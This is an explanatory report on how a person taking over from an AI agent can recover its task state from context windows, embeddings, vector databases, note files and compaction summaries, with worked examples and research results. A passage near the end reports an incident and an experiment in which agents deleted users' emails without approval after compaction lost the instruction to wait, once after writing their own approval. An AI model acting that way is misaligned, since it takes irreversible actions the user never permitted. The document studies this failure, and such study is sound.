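# What a person can recover from an AI agent's memory: embeddings, vector databases and learned summaries

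## What an agent remembers and what a person taking over needs

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. Companies have started to give agents work that lasts for weeks and involves more information than a model can process at once, so the program also keeps a memory made up of notes, summaries, databases and files. Developers build this memory for the agent to use, but sometimes a person has to take over the work without the agent, and the memory may be most of the information they have about it.

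Agents can stop in the middle of a job for ordinary reasons. In November 2026 Microsoft began offering some customers in the United States an agent called Autopilot. It runs in the cloud and keeps working after its owner has switched off the laptop, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) reported in *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* that Autopilot takes on jobs lasting days to weeks and has its own identity, memory and tools. An administrator can cut off its access, and it halts when it reaches its spending limit. The article adds that firms will probably need a way for people to pick up the work when that happens.

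A provider can also take the model away. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after the US government ordered it that afternoon to bar all foreign nationals from them (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 sessions that were already running ended with an error, according to the Estonian outlet am.ee (*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*), and an agent stopped that way can't write a handover note. Access came back on 1 July (Schenck, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026). The example is imperfect because Anthropic's other models stayed up for those nineteen days, so a customer could have pointed one of them at the same notes, and because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so nobody had months of work stored with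 it. But customers got no warning, and a model they had used for months could disappear just as fast.

### The loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The program combines the user's request and the standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and converts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each one has a number that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, and the program turns these back into text. That text is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

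Codex sends the whole prompt to the model again at each step. On step 41, the model has information about step 40 only because step 40 is still in the text it receives. The context window limits how long that text can get. It is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at one time, including the model's own output.

Anthropic's *Context windows* lists context windows of a million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, while OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, assumes about 800 tokens per page, which would make it 250. An agent can use up 200,000 tokens quickly. The demonstration agent in He's *Context engineering* (2026) has to read and compare eight review documents on ageing research, and the documents alone come to about 329,000 tokens. If the prompt is longer than the window, Anthropic's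 servers reject it with an error. Well before that point, the model gets worse at recalling what is in the prompt, which engineers call context rot.

An agent with months of work behind it therefore can't carry its history along in the prompt. The program has to keep most of it elsewhere and bring back pieces when they matter. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, wrote this down in a general form. Call the memory at step *t* *M*ₜ, the agent's current observation *o*ₜ, and the task *Q*. Then:

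- retrieval picks out what is relevant now: *m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *Q*)
- the model chooses an action: *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)
- the program updates the memory with the new material φₜ: *M*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*F*(*M*ₜ, φₜ))

Here *F* selects what looks useful later, and *E* merges it with what is already stored, resolving conflicts and removing entries of little value. *M* can be a plain text file, a database, a graph or a mixture of these.

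A person taking over inherits *M* but not π, the model that could make sense of a terse reminder, and they may not get *R* either. *F* and *E* also filter the contents of *M* for what is useful to π, which may not be what a person would have kept.

### An invented example

Take an invented agent that has handled supplier payments at a mid-sized firm for eight months. Among several thousand entries, its memory holds this one:

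> Hold invoice 4471 from Harlan Ltd until the credit note for 1,860 euros arrives; do not email their accounts desk.

A credit note is a supplier's document that reduces what the customer owes. The words of the entry do five different jobs:

| Words | Job |
|---|---|
| Hold invoice | goal |
| 4471; Harlan Ltd | identifier |
| 1,860 euros | amount |
| until the credit note arrives | condition |
| do not email their accounts desk | prohibition |

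A mistake in each row has a different consequence. If the condition is missing, the firm pays too early or never pays. If one digit of the identifier is wrong, the hold applies to another invoice. Even a correct amount is easy to misread, because 1,860 euros is the value of the credit note and the entry doesn't give the invoice total.

### Embeddings, retrieval and compaction

Many programs store an entry like this with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from the text. This model is usually separate from the one that runs the agent. It is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so a computer can search by meaning even when the query and the entry share no words.

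Real embeddings are long, but three made-up numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding model gives the Harlan entry the list *a* = (2, 1, 2), and gives another entry, "Book the lift engineer for Thursday", the list *b* = (−2, 2, 1). The agent now needs to know which bills the firm is not paying yet, and this question gets *q* = (2, 2, 1). Each list is an arrow from the origin into space, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

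cos(*a*, *q*) = (*a* · *q*) / (|*a*| |*q*|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For the Harlan entry that is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. The bottom is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together. |*a*| = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and |*q*| is also 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the lift engineer the dot product is −4 + 4 + 1 = 1 and the lengths are again 3 and 3, so the cosine is 1/9, or about 0.11. A cosine of 1, the highest possible value, means two arrows point the same way, so the question is far closer to the Harlan entry.

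By default, OpenAI's two current embedding models produce 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per text. Both scale every list to length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is always 1 and the dot product alone gives the cosine. A person who opens such a list sees pages of numbers like −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.000045 and −0.0240, none of which stands for "Harlan" or "4471" on its own. Embeddings measure only how related texts are, so an entry about invoice 4417 from the same supplier would probably get nearly the same list. Confusing the two invoices does little harm in a search but a lot in a payment run.

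A vector database holds the embeddings of all the entries. To search it, the program runs the agent's question through the same embedding model that processed the entries, compares the result with the stored embeddings, and takes the closest few. It then adds the text of those entries to the prompt, because the agent's language model can't use another model's embeddings. The text normally comes from the payload, which is the original wording, date, source and other fields that may be stored with each embedding. A successor can read the payload if it is there. Without it, they would have to try to reconstruct the text from the embeddings, a process called inversion. Some agents skip embeddings and keep pointers instead, such as file paths, saved queries and links, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls a "just in time" approach. Pointers are readable, but they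 are useful only to someone who can still open what they point to.

Compaction replaces the history in the prompt with something shorter when it nears the limit of the window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarizes the message history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. This has been described as "lossy by design". A milder method deletes old tool results but keeps a record of each call, on the grounds that the agent can repeat it. Whoever takes over may not be able to, because the agent's login may have been removed along with the agent. Codex also used plain-text summaries at first, but Bolin reports that it now calls a service that returns an encrypted item instead, which a person can't read.

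### The parts of task state

What the successor is looking for in all this is the task state, everything one must know to continue the work. For the invented payments agent it would include:

- the goal: pay suppliers what the firm owes them, on time and only once
- the rules: spending limits, who approves what, and side constraints, which are a user's standing instructions about how a task may be done (not emailing Harlan's accounts desk is one)
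- progress: which invoices the agent has paid, which it has only prepared, and which it sent to the bank without getting an answer
- open items: the credit note that has yet to arrive
- commitments: anything the agent has promised to others, for example that Harlan will get its money within five days of sending the credit note
- exact identifiers: invoice numbers, bank accounts, the email thread with the supplier
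- reasons for past decisions: why the agent is holding this invoice, and why nobody may email that desk

Progress is probably not the easiest of these, although it looks that way. Microsoft's office services failed for about a day on 12 and 13 November 2026, and Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* points out that a provider can report its service as healthy, but only the customer can find out which transactions went through. Hamilton's city council, in New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. The article doesn't mention any agent causing the outage or being affected by it, but its concern is that after the next outage an agent will reconnect, find an order unfinished and place it a second time. A person who takes over the payments and finds an invoice marked "sent to bank" could make the same mistake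 and pay it twice.

A successor also needs the reasons behind an instruction, though they may look like the least necessary part of the record. If the ban on emailing the accounts desk exists because fraudsters got into that mailbox, a phone call to Harlan is fine, and maybe a good idea. If it exists because the two firms' lawyers are in a dispute, the call is as bad as an email. The entry is consistent with both reasons, so a successor who has only the entry can obey the ban exactly and still do the wrong thing.

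### Four tests of legibility

An agent's memory is legible to a person taking over if they can read it, it is complete enough to act on, it is faithful to what happened, and it can be used without the model that wrote it. A memory can meet any one of these conditions and fail another, so a memory written in words is not necessarily legible.

An entry can be readable but incomplete. Suppose the agent shortens its entry to "Harlan Ltd: on hold, waiting for paperwork". A person taking over could read this but not act on it, because the invoice number, the amount and the prohibition are missing, and "paperwork" could mean any document.

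To save space, the firm's engineers set up the vector database without payloads, so it stores embeddings without the text they came from. The embedding of the Harlan entry was made from the right sentence and hasn't been altered since, but a person can't read it because it is only a list of 1,536 decimals.

An entry can be complete but not faithful. Suppose every field is filled in and the entry ends with "credit note received 3 March", but no credit note came. The successor releases the payment. They have less reason to hesitate than with the shortened entry, where they would notice the gap and ask about it.

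An agent can leave instructions that a person can read but can't use without the original embedding model. Suppose one of them is "for all current holds, search the memory for payments we are sitting on". Once the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can turn that query into a list of numbers comparable with the stored ones, so the search returns nothing. If the payloads exist, the successor can search them for the word "hold" instead, but will find only the entries in which the agent used that word.

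A careful reader can partly check three of these tests by looking at the memory alone. They can see whether the text is readable and whether an invoice number is missing, and a search that depends on a model that is no longer available will fail the first time they try it. Faithfulness is harder to check this way because a false entry can look exactly like a true one. To discover that the credit note never came, the successor needs a record the agent didn't summarise, such as the bank statement, the supplier's mail, or the raw log, which is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. Some products keep part of this record outside the agent's own memory. Mynavi News reported that Autopilot's sign-ins and actions are logged under the agent's own identity so that security staff can trace what it did.

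## Finding out where the agent's state is kept

The state of a long job is rarely all in one place. For the invented payments agent, part of it might be on a server in the firm's office, part in a database the firm rents, and part on the computers of the company that supplies the model. A successor has up to eight places to check:

- the context at the moment the agent stopped, meaning the prompt as the program last put it together. Anything the agent had found out since its last note may exist only here, and it can vanish when the program shuts down, so it is the most urgent thing to copy
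- compaction summaries
- note files that the agent wrote for its own later use
- a vector database
- a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, for example a link labelled "issued" from Harlan Ltd to invoice 4471
- raw logs
- work products on disk, such as a half-finished payment file
- model weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, which matter only if someone trained the model further on the agent's work

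Most agents will have only some of these. When two of them overlap, the successor should compare them. If the notes list invoice 4471 as on hold but the payment file includes it, one of them is wrong, and the successor couldn't tell that from reading only one.

### Three forms of memory

Hu and colleagues sort agent memory into three forms by where it is kept. Token-level memory is made of separate units outside the model, which a person can open, change or delete one at a time. Most of it is text, but it can also include images and audio. Parametric memory is in the model's weights, and the model uses it without looking anything up. Latent memory is in the numbers a model computes while it runs, such as its hidden states, which some programs save and reload.

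They also divide token-level memory by how its units connect. A flat store is a list or heap of entries. A planar store links them in a single graph, tree or table, and a hierarchical one has several layers, such as summaries linked to the documents beneath them. A successor can copy a flat store into a spreadsheet, but a copy of a graph without its links, or of summaries without the links to their sources, loses much of its value.

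The three forms are a useful but imperfect first guide to what a person can read. Hu and colleagues count the embedding of a text as part of flat token-level memory, although nobody can read it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides memory differently, grouping saved activations with the weights. It rates memory outside the model as the best supported for tracing an entry to its source and logging deletions, and memory inside the model as the worst. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers still use the less readable forms because a model that loads saved activations doesn't have to process the whole history again as text. The encrypted items that Codex gets back from compaction fit none of the three forms well, because a customer can't tell what is inside.

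### What memory systems write, overwrite and delete

Two agents that did the same work can leave behind very different memory stores, depending mostly on how their programs handled new facts that contradicted old ones.

The simplest approach is to leave every entry as it was. *Generative Agents* (2023) described a simulated village in which a language model played the inhabitants. The program wrote down each thing a villager perceived as a sentence, in a list called the memory stream, with the time of writing and the time of last access. It also asked the model to rate how important the event was from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. When a villager had to act, the program scored every entry:

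score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the villager last retrieved the entry, which gives 0.89 after a day and 0.03 after thirty days. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, sets every weight α to 1, and puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt.

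Suppose the payments agent used this score and hadn't looked at the Harlan entry for a month. The entry might get 0 for recency, 0.4 for importance and 1 for relevance, a total of 1.4. A note about Friday's payment run that the agent read an hour ago could get 1, 0.3 and 0.5, a total of 1.8, and so rank higher even for a question about Harlan. That ranking may suit an agent in the middle of a payment run, but not a person who wants to know what is outstanding.

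The villagers also "reflected" two or three times a day. The model generated questions about the latest 100 entries, retrieved entries relevant to each question and wrote conclusions, each with pointers to its evidence. One conclusion was that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". A successor can follow those pointers to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

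Nothing in this design deletes an entry, but the access time does change. It is useful because it shows which memories the agent was using just before it stopped. Searching the store through the agent's own search function would reset the access time, so a successor should copy the store first.

A growing list still has to share a small context window with everything else. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, borrowed a solution from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that a program seems to have more memory than the machine does. MemGPT works like this:

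1. The prompt has three parts: fixed instructions, a small notepad that the agent edits, and a queue of recent messages.
2. The program copies every message, incoming or outgoing, to a database called recall storage.
3. When the prompt fills, say, 70% of the window, the program warns the model. The model can then save what matters to the notepad or to another database, archival storage.
4. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages from the queue, and the model writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.

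The agent overwrites its notepad, and each summary replaces the one before, but recall storage keeps the messages indefinitely. A person who opens only the prompt may be reading a summary of a summary while the full exchange is still in the database. When Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 about details from five earlier chat sessions, it answered 32.1% of the questions correctly from a summary and 92.5% when it could search the messages through MemGPT. The sessions were only about a dozen messages long and each question asked about something specific, so searching was easier than it would be after eight months of payments.

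MemGPT's successor is a product called Letta. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes a design in which the notepad consists of memory blocks. The agent has one tool to replace a phrase in a block and another to rewrite the whole block. According to Letta's *Archival memory*, agents can add to the vector database and search it but can't easily change or delete what is there, though developers can. Letta has since moved its agents' long-term memory into files.

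Mem0, a memory product that developers attach to their own agents, originally let a model decide what to keep. In the design that *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes, a model reads each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program fetches the ten most similar stored entries. The model then chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing entry with it, delete an entry it contradicts, or do nothing.

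This keeps the store short, but it also lets a model destroy evidence. Suppose Harlan's accounts desk writes "the credit note is on its way", and the model takes this to contradict the entry that puts invoice 4471 on hold, so it deletes the entry. The successor finds no hold, and nothing in the list of memories to show there was one.

Mem0 gave up this method in April 2026. The company writes in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that updates had sometimes erased key information and deletions had sometimes removed facts that became relevant later. The new version only adds records, so it keeps both old and new facts. Commonplace's *Mem0*, a May 2026 review of the source code, confirms that the program now inserts new records and logs each addition. The new version can't restore what the old method erased. A store that began before the change probably has an older layer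 with only the facts that survived and a newer layer in which the successor has to work out which of two conflicting entries is still true.

The old version also often stored only what the user had said and ignored the agent's own statements, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3". In Mem0's own tests, the score on questions about what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2 with the new version. The payments agent's statements include its promises to suppliers, so a successor with an older store should look for commitments in the sent mail and the raw logs. The logs are also useful for long sessions, because Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, found that Mem0 wrote fewer entries as the researchers joined more sessions together.

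Zep stores facts in a knowledge graph and keeps old ones, marking them as superseded. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that Zep's graph engine, Graphiti, gives each fact two timelines. One covers when the fact was true, and the other covers when the system recorded it and when it stopped relying on it. *Time and Space* (2026) describes the same kind of design and adds that each fact stays linked to the episode it came from, such as a message.

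Say that Harlan changed banks on 1 June and the payments agent read the letter about it on 9 June. The graph would then hold two facts:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlan's account ends in 20 | 12 March | 1 June | 12 March | 9 June |
| Harlan's account ends in 88 | 1 June | | 9 June | |

If the agent paid Harlan on 4 June, the money went to an account that Harlan had already stopped using. With only one date per fact, the agent would seem to have ignored the new account number. The two timelines show that it didn't have the number yet, so the successor knows to ask whether the old bank returned the money. This works only if a model detected that the two facts conflict. Otherwise, both accounts look current.

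### Note files

Many coding agents keep notes in ordinary text files. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes files such as CLAUDE.md as later forms of an older principle, that an agent manages its own memory. MemGPT's agents did this earlier by editing their notepad, and Letta now uses text files for all its agents. According to Letta's *MemFS*, an agent's long-term memory is a folder of Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks). By default it has no vector index, and the agent finds things by opening and searching the files.

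A successor can tell from the folder's layout where to start. The program loads the files at the top of the folder into every prompt, so the agent had these notes at each step. Subfolders with an index file called MEMORY.md stay out of the prompt until the agent needs them.

Letta keeps the folder in git, a program that saves successive versions of a set of files. If the agent rewrites or deletes a note, the earlier version remains in the history. The successor should copy the whole repository, because the visible files alone don't include that history. They should also check the computer where the agent last ran, since an edit reaches other computers only after the agent has committed it (saved it as a version) and pushed it to the shared copy. If the agent ran only locally, that computer may have the only copy of everything. Letta stores conversations separately, outside the folder.

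The files may also have moved. Letta's *Context repositories* describes a routine that splits large notes, merges duplicates and rearranges everything into 15 to 25 files. The routine makes a backup first, but an old message may point to a file path that no longer exists.

People write some of a project's instruction files. A common example is AGENTS.md, which developers use to tell coding agents how to work in the project. A successor needs to know who wrote each rule, because "never email this supplier" could be the finance director's order or a guess the agent saved after one angry reply. *Agent memory*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive after its supporting material has left the context.

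### Inside a vector record

A record in a vector database typically has an identifier, a vector and a payload. An invented record for the Harlan entry might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 8c1f-0042 |
| Vector | 0.0121, −0.0347, 0.0083 and 1,533 more numbers |
| Payload: text | Hold invoice 4471 from Harlan Ltd until the credit note for 1,860 euros arrives; do not email their accounts desk. |
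| Payload: tags | supplier, hold |
| Payload: created | 14 April 2026, 09:12 |
| Payload: user | accounts-payable |

A program can use the identifier to fetch, change or delete this record without a search. The payload holds everything a person can read, and developers decide what goes into it. In Letta's archival memory, the agent supplies the text and the tags. *Letta (MemGPT) Technical Research Report*, a set of personal notes on the code, lists a vector and timestamps alongside them.

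If the text is in the payload, the successor can read the record without any model and mostly ignore the vector. Mem0's payloads also have a second copy of the text for keyword search, with words reduced to their dictionary forms, so "attending" becomes "attend". This copy reads badly, but it might be the only text left if someone has cleared the main text field.

Other systems store only a pointer in the payload, such as a file path and page number or a row number in another database. The successor then also needs access to that other store, and has to check whether the text there has changed since the program computed the vector. Different companies can host the two stores. Commonplace's review of Letta's server lists a conventional database as the main store, with separate vector services as an option.

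If a record holds only a vector, with neither text nor a pointer, the successor has to try inversion. They should first check the payloads of records from different months, because a developer may have changed the format.

### Searching and exporting

Nearly every store has a search function, which can help a successor find out more about something they already know of but is a bad way to learn what is in the store. To search for the ban on emailing Harlan's accounts desk, they would have to suspect that there is one. Agents have this problem too. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "memory blindness" when an agent doesn't know that a crucial fact is in its archive.

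Default settings also hide entries. In the upgraded version of Mem0, a search returns 20 results by default, down from 100, and leaves out any that score below 0.1 (Mem0's upgrade guide, *Open Source*). If the firm has sixty payments on hold, the successor sees at most twenty of them unless they change the setting. The memory service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sorts entries into facts, events, instructions and tasks, and computes vectors for all of them except tasks (Cloudflare's *How agent memory works*). Someone who searched only the vectors would miss the tasks, but could still find them through the service's text search or in the original messages, which it keeps word for word.

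Search by embedding also has a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) shows that the number of values in each embedding restricts which combinations of documents a search can return. For example, suppose every embedding has two values and length 1, so that each entry is a point on a circle. A question is also a point on the circle, and the two entries closest to it are always neighbours. If entries A, B, C and D lie in that order around the circle, no question can have A and C as its top two results. With 46 entries there are 1,035 possible pairs, but a search can return only the 46 pairs of neighbours.

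Longer embeddings allow many more combinations of documents to be retrieved, but at any fixed length, a large enough store has some combinations that no question can retrieve. LIMIT tests real models with artificial documents and questions whose right answers cover many different combinations of documents. The models tested had 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per embedding, and longer embeddings did better. Training a model on examples of the same kind helped very little, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the models' errors.

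LIMIT is deliberately hard, and a search for "Harlan" will usually find entries about Harlan. But a successor often wants entries that share a status rather than a subject, such as every payment on hold, every promise with a date, or every rule about who not to contact. These entries could be about any supplier, so their embeddings may be far apart.

Search also gets worse as a store grows. In Mem0's tests of its new version, the overall score fell from 64.1 with a million tokens of history to 48.6 with ten million. At ten million, the system scored 32.5 on resolving contradictions and 20.2 on putting events in order, both of which a successor has to do. Mem0 says this happens because similar content recurs in a history that long, and the system can't always pick the right entry among close matches.

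A full export avoids most of this. Letta and Mem0 both let developers list stored entries without a search. The successor should ask for everything, including superseded facts, edit histories, identifiers and vectors, and write down which embedding model produced the vectors. They also have to check how the list is filtered, because Mem0 stores entries under a user, an agent or a run, and a list for one user can leave out entries stored under the others.

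An export can be too long to read in full. One of Letta's examples is an agent with more than 30,000 archival entries. At 25 words each, that is 750,000 words, or about fifty hours of reading. But the successor can sort an export by date and search it for the exact string "4471" without matching 4417. They can also look up each invoice on the firm's own list of unpaid invoices. If an invoice isn't in the export, they know the memory has no entry for it, whereas if a similarity search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the entry is missing or the search failed.

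| Form of memory | What a person sees on opening it | What else they need to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Context when the agent stopped | Instructions, recent messages and tool results | A copy from before the program shut down |
| Compaction summary in text | A few pages of prose or lists | The raw log, to check it |
| Encrypted compaction item | A block of meaningless characters | The provider's servers |
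| Note files | Ordinary text | The git history, for earlier versions |
| Vector record with text | A sentence or paragraph, tags and dates | Access to the database |
| Vector record with a pointer | A path or row number | Access to the other store, with the text unchanged |
| Vector record alone | Hundreds or thousands of decimals | A method of inversion |
| Knowledge graph | Names joined by labelled links, sometimes with dates | A tool that exports the links, and the source messages |
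| Raw log | Every message and tool result in order, often at great length | Time, and exact terms to look for |
| Work products | Documents, spreadsheets or code | Outside records of what took effect, such as bank statements |
| Latent memory | Files of numbers | The model that produced them, or one built to use them |
| Model weights | Billions of numbers | A way to run the model and question it |

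## Reading the agent's summaries for what they left out

A successor will probably read the latest compaction summary first, because it is short and in ordinary words, and the model wrote it so that the work could continue. Experiments in 2026 found that these summaries usually keep the goal and the next steps but often lose standing instructions about how to do the work and what to leave alone. A successor can't tell from the summary alone whether an instruction was lost or never given.

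### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction usually starts when the context window is 90 to 95% full. After the model writes its summary, the program builds a new prompt from the system prompt (standing instructions that begin every prompt), the summary and an instruction to continue. Some programs also keep the latest messages word for word.

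Whether a rule survives compaction therefore depends on where someone stated it. If the payments firm put "never email Harlan's accounts desk" in the system prompt, the rule stays unchanged through every compaction. If the finance director typed it into the chat, the model has it afterwards only if the summary repeats it.

The instructions for writing the summary also differ. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of them. Anthropic's default prompt tells the model to write down anything helpful, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned, but doesn't mention the user's rules. The prompt for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences, where the model should write "(none)" if the user mentioned none. A successor can't be sure that "(none)" means the user set no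 rules, since the model would presumably write the same if it had overlooked one.

Most agents keep the full history in storage after compaction but stop sending it to the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example. If a coding session has 800,000 tokens of history and the agent writes a fresh 100,000-token summary of it for each question, each summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes with Fable 5. Agents instead build each new summary on the last one, as MemGPT does. A rule missing from one summary will be missing from all later ones unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it again in a file.

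### How much a summary can hold

Summaries grow much more slowly than the work they cover. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested how four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) summarize histories of different lengths. Histories of about 2,000 tokens produced summaries averaging 981 tokens, or 48% of the original length. Histories 48 times as long produced summaries of 3,015 tokens, or 3%. Telling the models to be "very detailed" instead of "concise" made little difference. The researchers suspect that the models learned a typical summary length during training.

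Each model also summarized the same history ten times. The summaries varied in length and content, and the differences tended to increase with longer histories. So the successor can't conclude that a fact missing from a summary was unimportant, because another run might have kept it.

Tirmazi and colleagues worked out how short a summary can be in principle. They treat compaction as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has the history *X* and must write a message *m* before she knows the question. Bob gets the message and a question *q*, but he can't see the history or ask Alice anything.

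- Alice writes the summary: *m* = Cond(*X*)
- Bob answers from it: answer = Int(*m*, *q*)

The one-way communication complexity of a problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's errors below a chosen rate. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest possible summary has exactly this length. The proof is short because compaction and the one-way message are the same pair of functions under different names. The result is useful because mathematicians already know the minimum for many kinds of question. These minimums hold for any reader, however clever, whether a person or a model.

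Like Bob, a successor will probably have questions that the summary doesn't cover, because the model wrote it to decide what to do next.

Bob may want to know whether the agent has already paid a certain invoice. If it has paid 15,000 of them, the summary must let him check any invoice number against the whole set. A Bloom filter can do this compactly. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an invoice, a program puts its number through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an invoice, the program works out its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the invoice is not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but the filter sometimes gives a false yes because other invoices may have set the same bits.

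For *N* items and a false-yes rate of ε, the filter needs

bits ≈ 1.44 × *N* × log₂(1/ε)

With 15,000 invoices and an error rate of 1%, log₂(100) is about 6.64, so the filter needs 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 144,000 bits. That is 18 kilobytes, or just under ten bits per invoice. Without the factor of 1.44, the formula gives about 100,000 bits, the minimum for any method that guarantees the same error rate and never misses a member. An error rate of 1% is poor for payments, because one in a hundred unpaid invoices would look paid.

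Tirmazi and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in a conversation and had the service compact it. They said in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others. In three rounds with different addresses, the error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. As a control, they asked the same questions with the full list still in the prompt. The error rate was 2%, so nearly all the errors came from the compaction.

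The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long, or 14,000 bits. A Bloom filter of that size would give a wrong answer about a third of the time. That comparison may be unfair, because a language model probably can't compute thousands of hash positions while it writes. The researchers also caution that they tested only one service, with one model, on one kind of question.

In all three summaries, the model wrote that it couldn't store the list and described it instead. It mentioned fake PayPal pages, malware addresses, genealogy sites and many pages about hockey in Montreal. It put the list's size at "8,000+" in one summary and at tens of thousands in another. A person could learn what sort of addresses were on the list, but not whether a particular one was. A summary of eight months of payments would have the same limits, so the successor would need the list of payments itself, from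 the bank or the accounting system.

### Instructions lost in a single compaction

Models leave many instructions out of their summaries, even though one instruction takes up far less space than a list of 15,000 items and would fit in almost any summary.

Wang and colleagues studied this using side constraints. Their first experiment recreates an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on getting AI systems to do what people intend, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. After a compaction, it reportedly began deleting her email.

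In the experiment, the model gpt-oss-120b had to go through an inbox of 460 messages and suggest which to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". A script replied with lines such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would give, because the researchers made only 20 runs and continued each one five times from the same summary, using a different phrase each time. Five of the 20 summaries contained the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from those five, and in 28 of the 75 that continued from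 the other 15.

Repeating the constraint right after the compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the model itself wrote something like an approval and then deleted an email. Another 47 sessions lacked the constraint but had no deletions, so a full inbox doesn't show a successor that the agent still had the constraint.

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to measure how common the loss is. They wrote 15 constraints by hand, such as a ban on opening files in a confidential folder, and added them one at a time to the first user message of long conversations. The conversations were ordinary chats, work with tools, and web research, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, a second model judged whether the constraint was still in the summary. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

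On average, 17% of the constraints survived. This is an average over very different methods:

| Method | Constraints kept, average over the three kinds of conversation |
|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns, or deleting words that look uninformative | about 0% |
| Summaries by open-weight models (four set-ups) | about 9% |
| Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model (two prompts) | about 50% |

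GPT-5.4-mini summarized longer conversations, and its results ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the kind of conversation. With OpenClaw's prompt, it kept nearly every constraint in web research and hardly any in ordinary chats. So a successor can't judge a summary by the model's name alone.

Retention was much higher for shorter histories. In conversations with tools, it reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, while at 100,000 tokens the best open-weight set-up kept 36%. The summaries were about the same length in both cases.

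Constraints were also more likely to survive if they came later in the conversation. With the same set-up, 36% survived from the first user message, 57% from a message halfway through and 80% from the last one. The researchers attribute this to the request for a summary coming at the end of the prompt, closest to the late messages. People often set out their basic rules at the beginning, where constraints were least likely to survive.

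Emphatic wording had a smaller effect. With Anthropic's prompt and gpt-oss-120b, putting "This is an important constraint:" before the instruction raised retention from 9% to 22%. Adding "For the rest of this session" brought it to 24%. Repeating a constraint in up to about ten messages helped, but retention improved little after thirty.

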